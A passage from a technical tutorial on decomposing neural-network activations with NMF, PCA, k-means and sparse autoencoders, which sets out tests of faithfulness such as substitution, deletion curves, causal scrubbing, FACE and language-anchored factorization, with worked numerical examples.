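For the image with only the bar, (2, 2, 0), with the two components held fixed and both scores starting at 1, the reconstruction is (1, 2, 1). The ratio is 4/3 for the bar and 2/3 for the diagonal, so the scores become 1.33 and 0.67. The next round gives 1.6 and 0.5, and further rounds approach the correct values of 2 and 0. Positive scores multiplied by positive ratios stay positive, so the non-negativity constraint needs no separate enforcement, but a score that starts at zero can never grow.

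Fel and colleagues explain that finding the best U and W together is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. With one matrix fixed, finding the other is an easy convex problem, so the two can be updated in turn. Neither step increases the error, but alternating leads to a local minimum that can depend on the starting values. Repeating the run from several random starts is therefore sensible, as it is for k-means. Scoring a new image is also easy, because W stays fixed and only U has to be found.

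### Factoring pixels, images and units together

Ordinary NMF on one layer doesn't connect a component to the input or to other layers. Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, gave each image a single set of scores and used it to reconstruct the pixels and the activations of several layers at once. With images as rows, their objective is to minimize

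‖D − FP‖² + ‖A₁ − FO₁‖² + ‖A₂ − FO₂‖²,

with no negative numbers in F, P, O₁ or O₂. D holds the pixels, A₁ and A₂ hold the flattened activations of two layers, and F holds the shared scores. Each component then has a picture in P and a pattern of units in O₁ and O₂. Colour images need a separate D and P for each colour channel.

Because the scores are shared, this is the same as placing the three tables side by side and running ordinary NMF on the result. The table with the most columns or the largest values therefore has the most influence. Schwalbe notes that the joint version needs much more memory than factoring the channels alone, but its link to parts of the input is somewhat more direct.

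Their network for MNIST has two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 channels, followed by one dense layer. They trained it for one pass over 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and test accuracy rose from 83% to 95%. They then factored the test images and both convolutional layers with 10 to 50 components. The networks trained on less data gave lower reconstruction errors at every rank. Networks trained on only some of the digits were also easier to compress. The pattern also appeared in a modified AlexNet, a larger network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

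Saini and Papalexakis conclude that poorer training is associated with lower rank, and suggest using rank to compare networks without test labels. They call the work "very preliminary", and there are two reasons for caution. First, their error measure comes from the raw objective, so it would also rise if longer training made the activations larger. Dividing the error by the total size of the activations would remove this problem. Second, low rank is also common in well-trained networks, as in the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues found in VGG-19, so it could mean either too little training or a successful late layer.

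Their follow-up work used a larger network, ResNet-18, with about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This dataset has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, such as trees or people, and the network never received the group labels. Many of the 20 components fitted to the pixels and three layers matched a group. One scored highest on willow, maple, pine and oak, and another on boy, woman, girl and baby.

The matches are less consistent in the full list, which Saini and Papalexakis (2020) provide in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*. It includes a component for telephone, cockroach and cup, one for lawn mower and camel, and one for motorcycle, bicycle and tiger. The table in the later paper, *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows only ten of the 20 components and omits these three.

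Both papers also compare the components' unit patterns within each layer. The patterns overlap less in deeper layers, and the 2020 paper finds the same in a VGG-11 network. This fits with how later layers tend to separate the classes.

The pixel patterns are harder to use. Each component has one fixed picture for all images, so it can't account for changes in an object's position from one image to another. For mountains and castles, the picture is blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom, roughly like an average landscape. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Saini and Papalexakis used each picture to highlight half the pixels of the component's top image. Most of the highlighted areas covered the object, but those for the cat and truck components tended to fall on the background.

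In a more revealing experiment, Saini and Papalexakis gave CIFAR-100 images to the network trained on CIFAR-10. One component grouped dolphins, whales and open plains, and it most affected the scores for the CIFAR-10 classes ship, airplane and bird. They point out that all of these tend to appear against blue. A label such as "sea animals" would not have captured this shared background.

### K-means, PCA and NMF compared

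The measurements comparing k-means, PCA and NMF all come from networks trained on large photographs, mostly from ImageNet, so they are only a guide to how the methods compare on small classifiers.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* fitted each method to the last layer of three networks, separately for ten ImageNet classes. The closest of the three to a small classifier is MobileNetV2:

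| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of scores equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| K-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Instability measures how much the components change when the method runs on different subsets of the images, so lower is better. The paper describes its sparsity measure as the share of non-zero scores, but the figures only make sense as the share of zeros. K-means gives each row one non-zero score, so a share of zeros of 0.95 implies 20 components. With 20 components, NMF uses about seven per row, and about 11 in ResNet50, where its share of zeros is 0.44.

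NMF loses little accuracy compared with PCA and is much more stable. PCA's instability may be partly due to the experimental design. In a late layer, activations for a single class vary little and in no strongly preferred direction, so the singular values can be close together and the directions unstable. Factoring all ten classes of a digit classifier at once should give more stable leading components.

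Working on one class at a time causes another problem for PCA. If every dog photograph contains a dog's head, the head hardly varies, and centring removes it. NMF can keep it as a component. PCA can also reconstruct negative activations, which a ReLU layer never produces, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in their training. K-means avoids this by replacing each row with an average of actual rows.

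In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) measured how reconstruction error affects predictions. They replaced the last convolutional activations of ResNet50 with reconstructions from 5 to 50 components, ran the remaining layers, and compared the new predictions with the originals. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of components grew, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more components, classifying from the PCA or NMF reconstructions reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

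Zhang and colleagues also tested how readable the components were to people. Each of 157 participants saw an image with one component's region highlighted and had to choose which of five sets of example images showed the same component. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
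| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With only about 17 people in each group, the other two comparisons could have missed a real difference. PCA was at a disadvantage because the example images came only from the high-scoring end of each component, and a PCA component has two meaningful ends.

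Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first setting, people who saw PCA components were right half as often as those who saw NMF components, yet reported nearly the same confidence (78.3% and 77.7%). A person may therefore find a component's example images convincing but be unable to recognize the component elsewhere.

For a small classifier, NMF is a good first choice for finding nameable parts in the activations, and PCA for finding how many dimensions are needed to describe them. K-means is useful when the rows of the activation matrix fall into separate groups.

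### Which parts affect the output

NMF can find parts that are easy to recognize but don't affect the prediction, because its objective doesn't include the class scores. CRAFT measures each part's effect on the prediction after the factorization. Two later approaches, FACE and contribution decomposition, use the network's output in the decomposition itself.

CRAFT collects images that the network assigns to one class, whether or not the assignment is correct, and cuts random crops from them. It averages each channel over the positions of a crop and applies NMF to the averages. Then it multiplies each component's score by a random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations, and runs the remaining layers to get an output Y. The importance of component i is its total Sobol index,

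Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y).

The i-th index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only the i-th multiplier varies. If the output is a sum and two components contribute 3 and 1 at full strength, their indices are 9/10 and 1/10. A contribution of −3 would also give 9/10, so the index measures a component's importance but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

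The index also includes joint effects. If the output is the product of the two multipliers, so that both parts must be present, each component has an index of 4/7. The two indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect. The gradient at a point where both parts are absent would be zero for each component.

Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV, a gradient-based ranking, in a large ImageNet network. They removed components in order of importance, then added them in the same order, and measured the class score at each step. Across more than 100,000 images, the score fell and rose faster with the Sobol ranking. Sobol indices are more useful in convolutional layers than in the penultimate layer of a small classifier, where their advantage should be slight because each component's effect on the logits can be calculated directly.

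CRAFT can also split a component that is hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores on that component and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer. When participants were asked whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the narrower one, they chose the narrower group about 75% of the time.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heatmaps showing where a network finds its evidence did little to help people understand it in complex cases. The tests of CRAFT similarly measured understanding, by having people study explanations and then predict the network's decisions on new images. For a husky and wolf classifier with a hidden bias, people who studied CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who had seen none, compared with 1.34 times for the best heatmap method. For fossil leaves, the two methods scored almost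 the same, at 1.15 and 1.13. For two similar species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, meaning people did worse with its explanations than without them.

Zhang and colleagues use a matrix with one row per position, so its layout doesn't make grass at the top of an image a different concept from grass at the bottom. Fel and colleagues object that the method separates the two, but that objection applies instead to the flattened activations in Saini and Papalexakis's joint factorization.

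### Sparse autoencoders

NMF becomes pointless when k reaches the number of channels, because each channel can then be its own component, which fits the data perfectly. Under the superposition hypothesis, this limit may be too low, because a network can represent many more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few of the concepts are present at a time.

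Finding such concepts requires an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder learns one by training a small network to reconstruct each row x of the activation matrix:

z = σ(E(x − b₀) + b), x̂ = Dz + b₀.

The encoder weights E and biases b turn the activations into scores z. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the columns of D are the dictionary directions, each of length 1. A common training objective is

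‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₚ),

where λ sets the price of using the dictionary.

Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can be written as one unit of each of the first two directions, with a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.41 units of the diagonal, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so minimizing the penalty selects the diagonal. That choice is right if the diagonal represents a separate concept but wrong if the other two concepts happened to occur together, and the activation alone is not enough to tell which is true.

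The penalty also makes the scores too small. For an activation of length 1 along a single direction, the objective for a score z is (1 − z)² + λz, and the best score is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. The TopK design avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty on size and keeping only the k largest scores.

### Correlated features on MNIST

A standard sparse autoencoder computes all its scores in one step, which works poorly when dictionary directions overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four such designs on MNIST. These experiments decompose the images themselves rather than a classifier's activations, so the dictionaries describe handwriting and give no evidence about what a digit classifier computes.

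If a dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), the input a has a dot product of 1 with a and 0.8 with b. An encoder that uses these dot products as scores assigns b a large coefficient, although none of b is present. Training can adjust the encoder's weights and thresholds to reduce such errors, but one-step recovery is guaranteed only when the directions are nearly perpendicular. Costa and colleagues argue that the standard designs are therefore biased towards nearly perpendicular dictionaries.

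Their alternative, MP-SAE, builds on matching pursuit, an older method that chooses one direction at a time:

1. Start with the whole input (minus a learned offset) as the remainder.
2. Choose the direction with the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Add that amount of the direction to the reconstruction and subtract it from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

For the input a, the first step selects a with a score of 1 and leaves no remainder, so b correctly gets zero. But the method is greedy, so it can still divide a mixture wrongly. For the input 2a + b, which is (2.8, 0.6), the first step scores a at 2.8 instead of 2, and the second scores b at 0.36 instead of 1. The procedure that Costa and colleagues print looks for the largest positive match, so here it can't go back and reduce the score of a.

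With a dictionary of 1,000 directions, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than all four standard designs at every level of sparsity. With ten active directions, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The simplest standard design, which uses ReLU, learned directions that look like whole digits, and the other three learned mostly pen strokes. MP-SAE learned both kinds of direction. Its first steps usually select one close to a whole digit, and later steps add strokes to correct the outline.

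MP-SAE's dictionary contains more overlapping directions than the other dictionaries, but the directions it selects for a single image overlap less. This suits handwritten digits, since a zero and a six share most of a curve. Parts of digits may also overlap in a classifier's activations, so it is worth trying more than one encoder on them. Costa and colleagues also found that MP-SAE better reconstructed the activations of four large vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2.

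### Does a layer with few channels need more directions?

Costa and colleagues say that researchers have rarely evaluated sparse autoencoders in small, controlled settings. Their MNIST experiments don't show whether small classifiers use superposition, and neither do the sparse autoencoders that others have trained on InceptionV1, a much larger ImageNet network. For a network with ten classes, any argument about superposition has to start from the number of dimensions in each layer.

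There is little reason to expect superposition in the penultimate layer of the simple digit network. The layer has 64 units, and ten class directions need at most ten dimensions, or nine after neural collapse, which leaves plenty of room for differences within each class. Garrod and Keating's arrangement, with ten classes paired at opposite ends of five axes, is a mild form of superposition because two classes share each axis. A dictionary of ten directions could separate the classes, and that is still far fewer directions than the layer's 64 units.

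A dictionary fitted to the first convolutional layer's activations may mostly repeat what the layer's filters already do. Before ReLU, the layer's 32 channels span at most nine dimensions, so the filters already form an overcomplete dictionary for small patches, and ReLU sets many of their outputs to zero.

Superposition is more plausible in a narrow, deeper layer. In Saini and Papalexakis's MNIST network, each of the 20 channels in the second layer is computed from a 5 by 5 block across ten input channels, or 250 numbers. Handwriting could easily contain more than 20 useful local patterns at that scale, and most of them are absent from any one patch. If the network uses more than 20, PCA and NMF with 20 or fewer components would have to merge some.

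Reconstruction error alone cannot show how many directions a dictionary should have. Strokes occur at every angle, so a dictionary with eight stroke directions can reduce its error by splitting them into 16, and then into 32, even if the network does not distinguish between the finer angles. A more informative approach is to train several autoencoders from different random starts and keep only the directions that recur. If removing one of two similar directions changes the logits differently from removing the other, the network probably uses the distinction between them.

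The dictionary should also be fairly small. On the large vision models, Costa and colleagues used 25 times as many directions as dimensions. For the 64-unit layer, that would mean 1,600 directions and, if the encoder and dictionary are separate, 204,800 weights between them. That is about half the size of the entire digit network the decomposition is meant to simplify. One could start with NMF at 10 to 20 components, then train a sparse autoencoder with two or three times as many directions as channels to see whether the extra directions separate anything that NMF had merged.

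## Testing whether a decomposition is faithful to the network

A decomposition can closely reconstruct a layer's activations and still misrepresent how the network classifies images. The claim that a decomposition is "faithful" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The components rebuild the activations | Reconstruction error | The small part left out may decide the class |
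| The components preserve the output | Substitution into the network | Many other sets of components may preserve it too |
| The components cause the output | Deletion, insertion and resampling | A component may matter for a different reason than its label suggests |
| The components mean what their labels say | New images, edited images and causal scrubbing | The label may fail on other kinds of images |

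An exact reconstruction preserves the output because the later layers receive the same numbers as before. But a useful decomposition has to simplify, so some error remains. In the four-image example, the component that explained 80% of the variance captured none of the difference between the classes.

A decomposition can preserve the network's output without showing that its individual components cause that output. The penultimate layer of the simple digit network has 64 units, so any 64 perpendicular directions, even random ones, reconstruct its activations exactly and therefore preserve every prediction.

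A component can affect the network's output and still be mislabeled. Saini and Papalexakis found a component for dolphins, whales and open plains that affected the class scores, but labeling it "sea animals" would have been misleading because it also covered the plains.

### Reconstruction error and substitution

A convenient measure of reconstruction error is

E = Σ‖h − h′‖² / Σ‖h − μ‖²,

where h is a row of activations, h′ is its reconstruction, μ is the mean row and the sums run over all rows. E is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always using the mean.

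The substitution test feeds the reconstruction back into the network. For SVD with centring, the reconstruction is

h′ = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ),

where the k columns of V are the components. In a convolutional layer, the experimenter makes this replacement at every position, runs the remaining layers and compares the new output with the original one. For NMF or a sparse autoencoder, h′ is the method's own reconstruction.

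Counting changed predictions is the simplest comparison, but it misses changes in confidence. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original class probabilities p with the new ones q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p꜀ ln(p꜀/q꜀).

If the probabilities of two classes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted class stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, applied this test to CRAFT and to Zhang and colleagues' earlier NMF method. They used photographs that ResNet-34, a much larger network than a digit classifier, had classified correctly. After CRAFT's reconstruction, the network still classified only 40% of the photographs of trains correctly. For English springer spaniels, both methods preserved the predicted class, but the KL divergence was high.

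In the penultimate layer, a formula shows why a small error can matter. If w is the difference between two classes' weights, substitution changes their logit difference by

−w · (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ),

where I is the identity matrix. Only the part of the error that lies along w counts. If w has length 50, an error of length 0.1 can change a logit difference from 2 to −3, which lowers the first class's probability from 0.88 to 0.05 when there are only two classes.

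A low reconstruction error limits how much the predictions can change, because a trained network's weights are fixed, so Bhusal and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it gives no control over them. But the limit in this example is 5, which is too loose to be much use when the original difference is only 2. It is therefore safer to run the substitution than to infer its result from the reconstruction error.

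### Comparison with random directions

A good substitution result should be compared with a baseline, such as a random subspace of the same dimension k, which the experimenter can construct by drawing k random directions and orthogonalising them. On average, a random nine-dimensional subspace of a 64-unit layer keeps 9/64, or about 14%, of the squared length of a centred activation. If nine singular vectors preserve the predictions and random subspaces don't, the singular vectors span a subspace that the later layers depend on.

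A second control is to rotate the components within the subspace they span. The reconstruction and the network's output stay the same, but each component points in a different direction. If the rotated components do as well in the causal tests as the originals, the evidence supports the subspace but not the individual components.

Training a new classifier on the component scores changes the comparison. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that do this. A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps the trained network fixed up to some layer and projects that layer's activations onto K directions, each representing a concept such as "striped". A new classifier then predicts the class from the K scores.

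Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only a new single-layer linear classifier. For CIFAR-100, they used activations from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. Accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. With the same number of directions, the established concept methods did only slightly better than random directions.

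This is less surprising when the activations occupy few dimensions. Suppose every activation in a two-unit layer is a multiple t of (1, 2). The arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a score of 2.2t, so dividing by 2.2 recovers t and therefore the whole activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random projections are almost certain to preserve all the information in them, and a linear step can undo the projection. After complete neural collapse in a ten-class network, nine random directions would therefore preserve all the information in the penultimate layer.

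High accuracy from a new classifier trained on the component scores is poor evidence that the components are meaningful. Substituting the reconstructed activations into the original network is a stricter test, because the later layers can't adapt to them. NMF and sparse autoencoders still allow some adaptation, since they learn how to turn scores back into activations, so a fair random baseline for them would also have a trained decoder.

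### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests whether the output depends on the components. The experimenter ranks the components by importance, removes them one at a time and records the accuracy after each step. With m of the k components gone, the later layers receive

uₘ₊₁wₘ₊₁ + … + uₖwₖ,

where uᵢ is the image's score on component wᵢ. Insertion starts from a blank activation and adds the components in the same order, so after m steps the layers receive u₁w₁ + … + uₘwₘ.

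Bhusal and colleagues score deletion by the area above the accuracy curve and insertion by the area below it. The deletion score is close to 1 if accuracy falls to zero after the first removal, and 0.5 if it falls in a straight line.

The two tests can disagree because a network may have more evidence than it needs for a prediction. Suppose two components each add 3 to a logit difference and the bias subtracts 2. The difference is 4 with both components, 1 with either one and −2 with neither, so each component is sufficient for the prediction but neither is necessary.

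Bhusal and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a steep drop in accuracy, but a method can also improve its deletion score by packing the evidence into one component. If a network relies equally on ten parts of an object, accuracy should fall gradually for a decomposition that recovers all ten. A single component equal to the class's average activation would make accuracy fall more steeply but reveal nothing about the parts.

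Both sums also omit whatever the decomposition failed to reconstruct. Another useful test is to run the network on only that remainder, which for SVD is h − VVᵀ(h − μ). If the network still classifies most images correctly, it did not need the components.

### Why zero is often the wrong replacement

Removing a component usually means setting its score to zero, but zero may be a score that no image produces. In the four-image example, image 3 has activations of (4, 2). Removing the component along (1, 1)/√2 leaves (1, −1), which a ReLU layer can't produce, so a wrong prediction may result from the negative activation rather than from losing the component.

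Setting a component to zero can also make it look essential when it is uninformative. Suppose a channel outputs 5 for every image, and the next layer's bias cancels its effect. The channel can't help the network tell images apart, but setting it to zero changes the logit difference by 5 for every image, which could reverse many predictions.

Replacing the score with its average solves this problem but can produce a score that no image has. For example, if half the images score 0 on a component and half score 10, the average is 5. In a collapsed network, replacing all the component scores with their averages moves every image to the centre of the class means, where no training image lies.

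The blank activation also sets a floor for deletion curves. When every component is zero, a linear last layer outputs only its biases, so the network predicts the same class for every image. Its accuracy is then 25% with four equally common classes, or 10% with ten equally common digits. The 25% floor may partly explain the lower deletion scores that Bhusal and colleagues report for a four-class task with photographs of faces, which they attribute to the small number of features the task requires.

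### Resampling and causal scrubbing

Resampling ablation replaces a component's score with the score of another image, chosen at random. For an SVD component v, the new activation is

h̃ = h + vvᵀ(h* − h),

where h* comes from the other image. For NMF, the equivalent is h + (uᵢ* − uᵢ)wᵢ. The constant channel from the earlier example now has no effect, as it should, because every image supplies the same value.

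The network produces each resampled score for some image, but the combination of scores may be new. Giving image 3 the first-component score of image 2 changes (4, 2) to (2, 0), which matches none of the four images. Repeating the swap with many images shows whether the result depends on a few unusual combinations.

The choice of replacement image determines what the test measures. Swapping a component's scores between images of different classes tests whether the component helps to separate those classes, while swapping them between images of the same class tests whether differences within that class matter.

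Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organization Redwood Research developed, turns resampling into a test of a full explanation. For the digit network, the explanation might be that one component carries only the presence of a loop and that the network ignores a second component. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose an image, such as an 8.
2. Replace its score on the first component with that of a random digit that also has a loop, such as a 6.
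3. Replace its score on the second component with that of any random digit.
4. Run the remaining layers, repeat for many images and measure the accuracy.

If the explanation is right, these swaps exchange only things that make no difference to the network, so accuracy should hardly change. A common summary is the share of performance recovered,

(scrubbed − baseline) / (original − baseline),

where the baseline comes from swapping everything at random. With an original accuracy of 98%, a scrubbed accuracy of 89% and a baseline of 10%, the explanation recovers 90% of the performance.

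This procedure tests a component's label, which a deletion curve does not. If the first component responds to thick strokes instead of loops, swapping it between a thin 8 and a thick 6 may change the prediction even though both digits have loops. But a vague explanation can pass too easily. In the extreme case, the claim that a component carries "everything about this particular image" allows no swaps, so it always recovers 100%. A high score is informative only if the explanation permits many swaps between images that differ in other ways.

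Editing images checks the same label more directly. If a component represents loops, closing a gap in a handwritten 3 should raise the component's score, while thickening the stroke shouldn't.

### New and shifted images

Each test described so far should use images held out from fitting the decomposition. The test may still be too easy if those images resemble the ones used for fitting.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of balanced brackets and on code completion. They then simplified the networks' internal representations with methods such as SVD and clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of data than on data that required the network to generalize. In some cases the original network generalized and its simplified version failed, while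 in others the simplified version generalized better.

Both kinds of mismatch are failures of faithfulness. A simplified version that generalizes better than the network would hide one of the network's weaknesses.

SVD ranks directions by how much activations vary along them in the images used to fit it, so it may drop a direction that hardly varies in those images but matters in others. For example, a digit classifier might have a direction that responds to strong slant. If few training digits slant strongly, removing that direction would change few predictions for ordinary digits but many for rotated ones.

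These were transformers, and a direct equivalent for small image classifiers still seems to be missing. The nearest evidence comes from Schmalwasser and colleagues, who trained a five-layer convolutional network on synthetic images called Elements. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, and the final task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They learned concept directions in the third layer from different sets of images:

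| Measure | Concepts learned from task images | Concepts learned from very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy on the images used for learning | 100% | 98% |
| Concept accuracy on task images | 100% | 77% |
| Class accuracy with a newly trained classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Class accuracy with a fixed, correct rule from concepts to classes | 100% | 21% |

The newly trained classifier reached perfect accuracy by compensating for the faulty concept scores, which hid the problem until the fixed rule exposed it. The experiment only partly parallels the work of Friedman and colleagues, because its concepts came with labels and it did not measure agreement with the original network. It does show that directions in a small convolutional network can keep their accuracy on one set of images and lose much of it on another.

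Schmalwasser and colleagues also found a way to predict poor transfer of concept directions without concept labels for the new images. They trained a classifier to tell the activations of two image sets apart. The more easily it separated them, the worse the directions transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

A simple, direct test on CIFAR-10 would be to fit an SVD to the activations from ordinary training images, choose a rank that changes few predictions on ordinary test images, and then count how many predictions change on blurred or recoloured ones. Predictions must be compared with the original network's, not with the true labels, because the original network will also make more mistakes on the altered images. Manovi's nine-direction replacement in VGG8b is a natural candidate for this test.

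### Mistaken labels

Some labelling errors reduce accuracy more than others. On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly changed 25% of the correct concept labels before learning the directions, and the fixed rule still classified 98% of the task images correctly. With labels from each of three pretrained vision models instead, its accuracy was 78%, 54% and 4%.

Labelling errors distort a learned direction mainly when they follow a pattern that the activations also contain. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, but if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the learned direction will track water. A person who names components by looking at their top images can make the same kind of mistake, and looking at more images of the same kind won't correct it.

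In the random-error experiment, the learned directions were nearly perpendicular to the reference directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, yet they identified the concepts on task images with 98% accuracy. One possible reason is that the activations don't fill the whole space, so adding a vector perpendicular to all of them changes a direction without changing any image's score. Comparing scores on the same images is therefore safer than comparing directions alone.

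### Untrained networks and repeated seeds

Decomposing an untrained copy of the network, with the same layers but random weights, shows how much of a decomposition comes from the images and the architecture. Digits contain strokes at many angles, so even random filters can yield components that look like stroke detectors. If people can name the untrained network's components as easily as the trained network's, the names are poor evidence of what the network learned.

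The untrained copy has no meaningful predictions to preserve, so it is a better control for labels and clusters than for substitution. Researchers can also train the same simple classifier on each network's component scores and compare the accuracies.

Random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, affect both the fitting of the decomposition and the training of the network. Refitting the decomposition to the same activations with a new seed shows whether the components depend on the starting values. Retraining the network with a new seed shows whether they depend on one particular set of weights. Directions from separately trained networks can't be meaningfully compared channel by channel, because channel 5 in one network has no link to channel 5 in the other, but components can be matched by their scores on the same images.

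Two networks trained on the same task may solve it differently, and faithful decompositions of them should then differ too. A component that doesn't reappear after retraining is therefore not necessarily wrong. It is more worrying if repeated decompositions of the same network produce different components, because the network hasn't changed.

### FACE: penalizing changed predictions

One repair is to include the network's output in the factorization. FACE minimizes

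½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(p‖q), subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where p and q are the class probabilities from the original and the reconstructed activations. The number λ sets the price of changing the predictions. The multiplicative updates of ordinary NMF no longer apply, so Bhusal and colleagues alternate small gradient steps for U and W and set any negative entry to zero.

They fitted 25 components to each class separately and tested the result on correctly classified images. These are the results for ten ImageNet classes on MobileNetV2, the smaller of their two networks. Higher values in the last column mean that a few components dominate the importance scores more strongly.

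| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion | Dominance of a few components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' NMF | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.916 | 0.346 | 0.605 |
| CRAFT | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.646 | 0.805 |
| FACE | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.974 | 0.882 | 0.947 |

Zhang and colleagues' method reconstructed the activations most accurately but was the worst at preserving the classifier's output probabilities. FACE's KL divergence was less than half that of Zhang and colleagues' method. Deletion scores are higher when a few components dominate, so part of FACE's advantage in deletion may come from concentrating the evidence in a few components.

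FACE and CRAFT must differ in more than the penalty, perhaps in how they search for a solution. Adding a penalty can't improve on the best reconstruction that plain NMF can reach, yet FACE had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six combinations of network and dataset. Varying λ within FACE gives cleaner evidence of the penalty's effect. On ResNet-34, a small penalty improved both insertion and deletion. A very large penalty made them much worse on the two datasets with many classes.

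That decline makes sense because the penalty depends only on the network's output. In the penultimate layer of a ten-class network with 64 units, at most nine directions affect the class probabilities. Errors in the other 55 don't change the KL term, so only the reconstruction term keeps those parts of the activations realistic.

FACE does not settle the fourth claim. In photographs of gray-haired people, its top component highlighted facial features, while CRAFT's highlighted hair. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on the face. Changing the hair colour in the photographs would be a good way to test this. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people find FACE's components easy to understand.

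### Language-anchored decomposition

Ordinary NMF finds components first and leaves the naming for later. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches each position in an image. These scores form a fixed matrix S, and the method looks only for the components:

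minimize ½‖A − SW‖² subject to W ≥ 0.

For a new image, the components stay fixed and the method finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild its activations.

On 500 ImageNet classes and ResNet-34, this approach had a deletion score of 0.902, compared with 0.939 for FACE and 0.808 for CRAFT. Its insertion score of 0.973 was the highest of the methods compared. Akash and colleagues then let the method learn the scores as well, which turns it back into plain NMF. The reconstruction still preserved the predicted class at a rate of 1.000, but the deletion score fell to 0.507, so preserving the output didn't guarantee a good result in the causal test.

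They attribute the drop to the loss of the language anchor, but CRAFT also uses plain NMF without phrases and scored 0.808. CRAFT averages activations over image crops, while the unanchored version factors activations at single positions, so the way the activation matrix is built may matter as much as the language anchor.

Perfect agreement on the predicted class is also easy to reach when each factorization covers only one class. Replacing every activation with the class average would probably preserve most predictions too, as replacing activations with cluster averages does when the clusters match the classes. Any single-class test should include the class average as a one-component baseline.

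On MobileNetV3-Large, a compact ImageNet network, the method preserved 99.9% of the predictions, compared with 85.6% for FACE and 83.9% for CRAFT. FACE's penalty therefore doesn't guarantee preserved predictions on every network.

The components' names are less well supported than the numerical results. Akash and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies skin lesions and got a deletion score of only 0.418, although this still beat FACE and CRAFT. They report as a limitation that phrases such as "fluid filled" highlighted a ring around the lesion rather than its interior, where a dermatologist would find much of the diagnostic evidence. Fixing the phrases in advance gives every component a name, but that name is still a hypothesis about what the component represents. A useful control would repeat the fit with phrases from an unrelated class.

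For MNIST, CLIP would have to find the parts of a 28 by 28 pixel image that match phrases such as "upper loop", which may not work well. With a synthetic labelling rule, the experimenter could supply the correct maps instead.

### Contribution decomposition

As a third repair, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, replace each activation in the table with an estimate of how much the unit contributed to the output, then factor the table.

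In the four-image example, the logit difference is channel 1 minus channel 2. Both channels have an activation of 5 on image 1, but their contributions relative to zero are 5 and −5. The activation table doesn't show that their effects are opposite.

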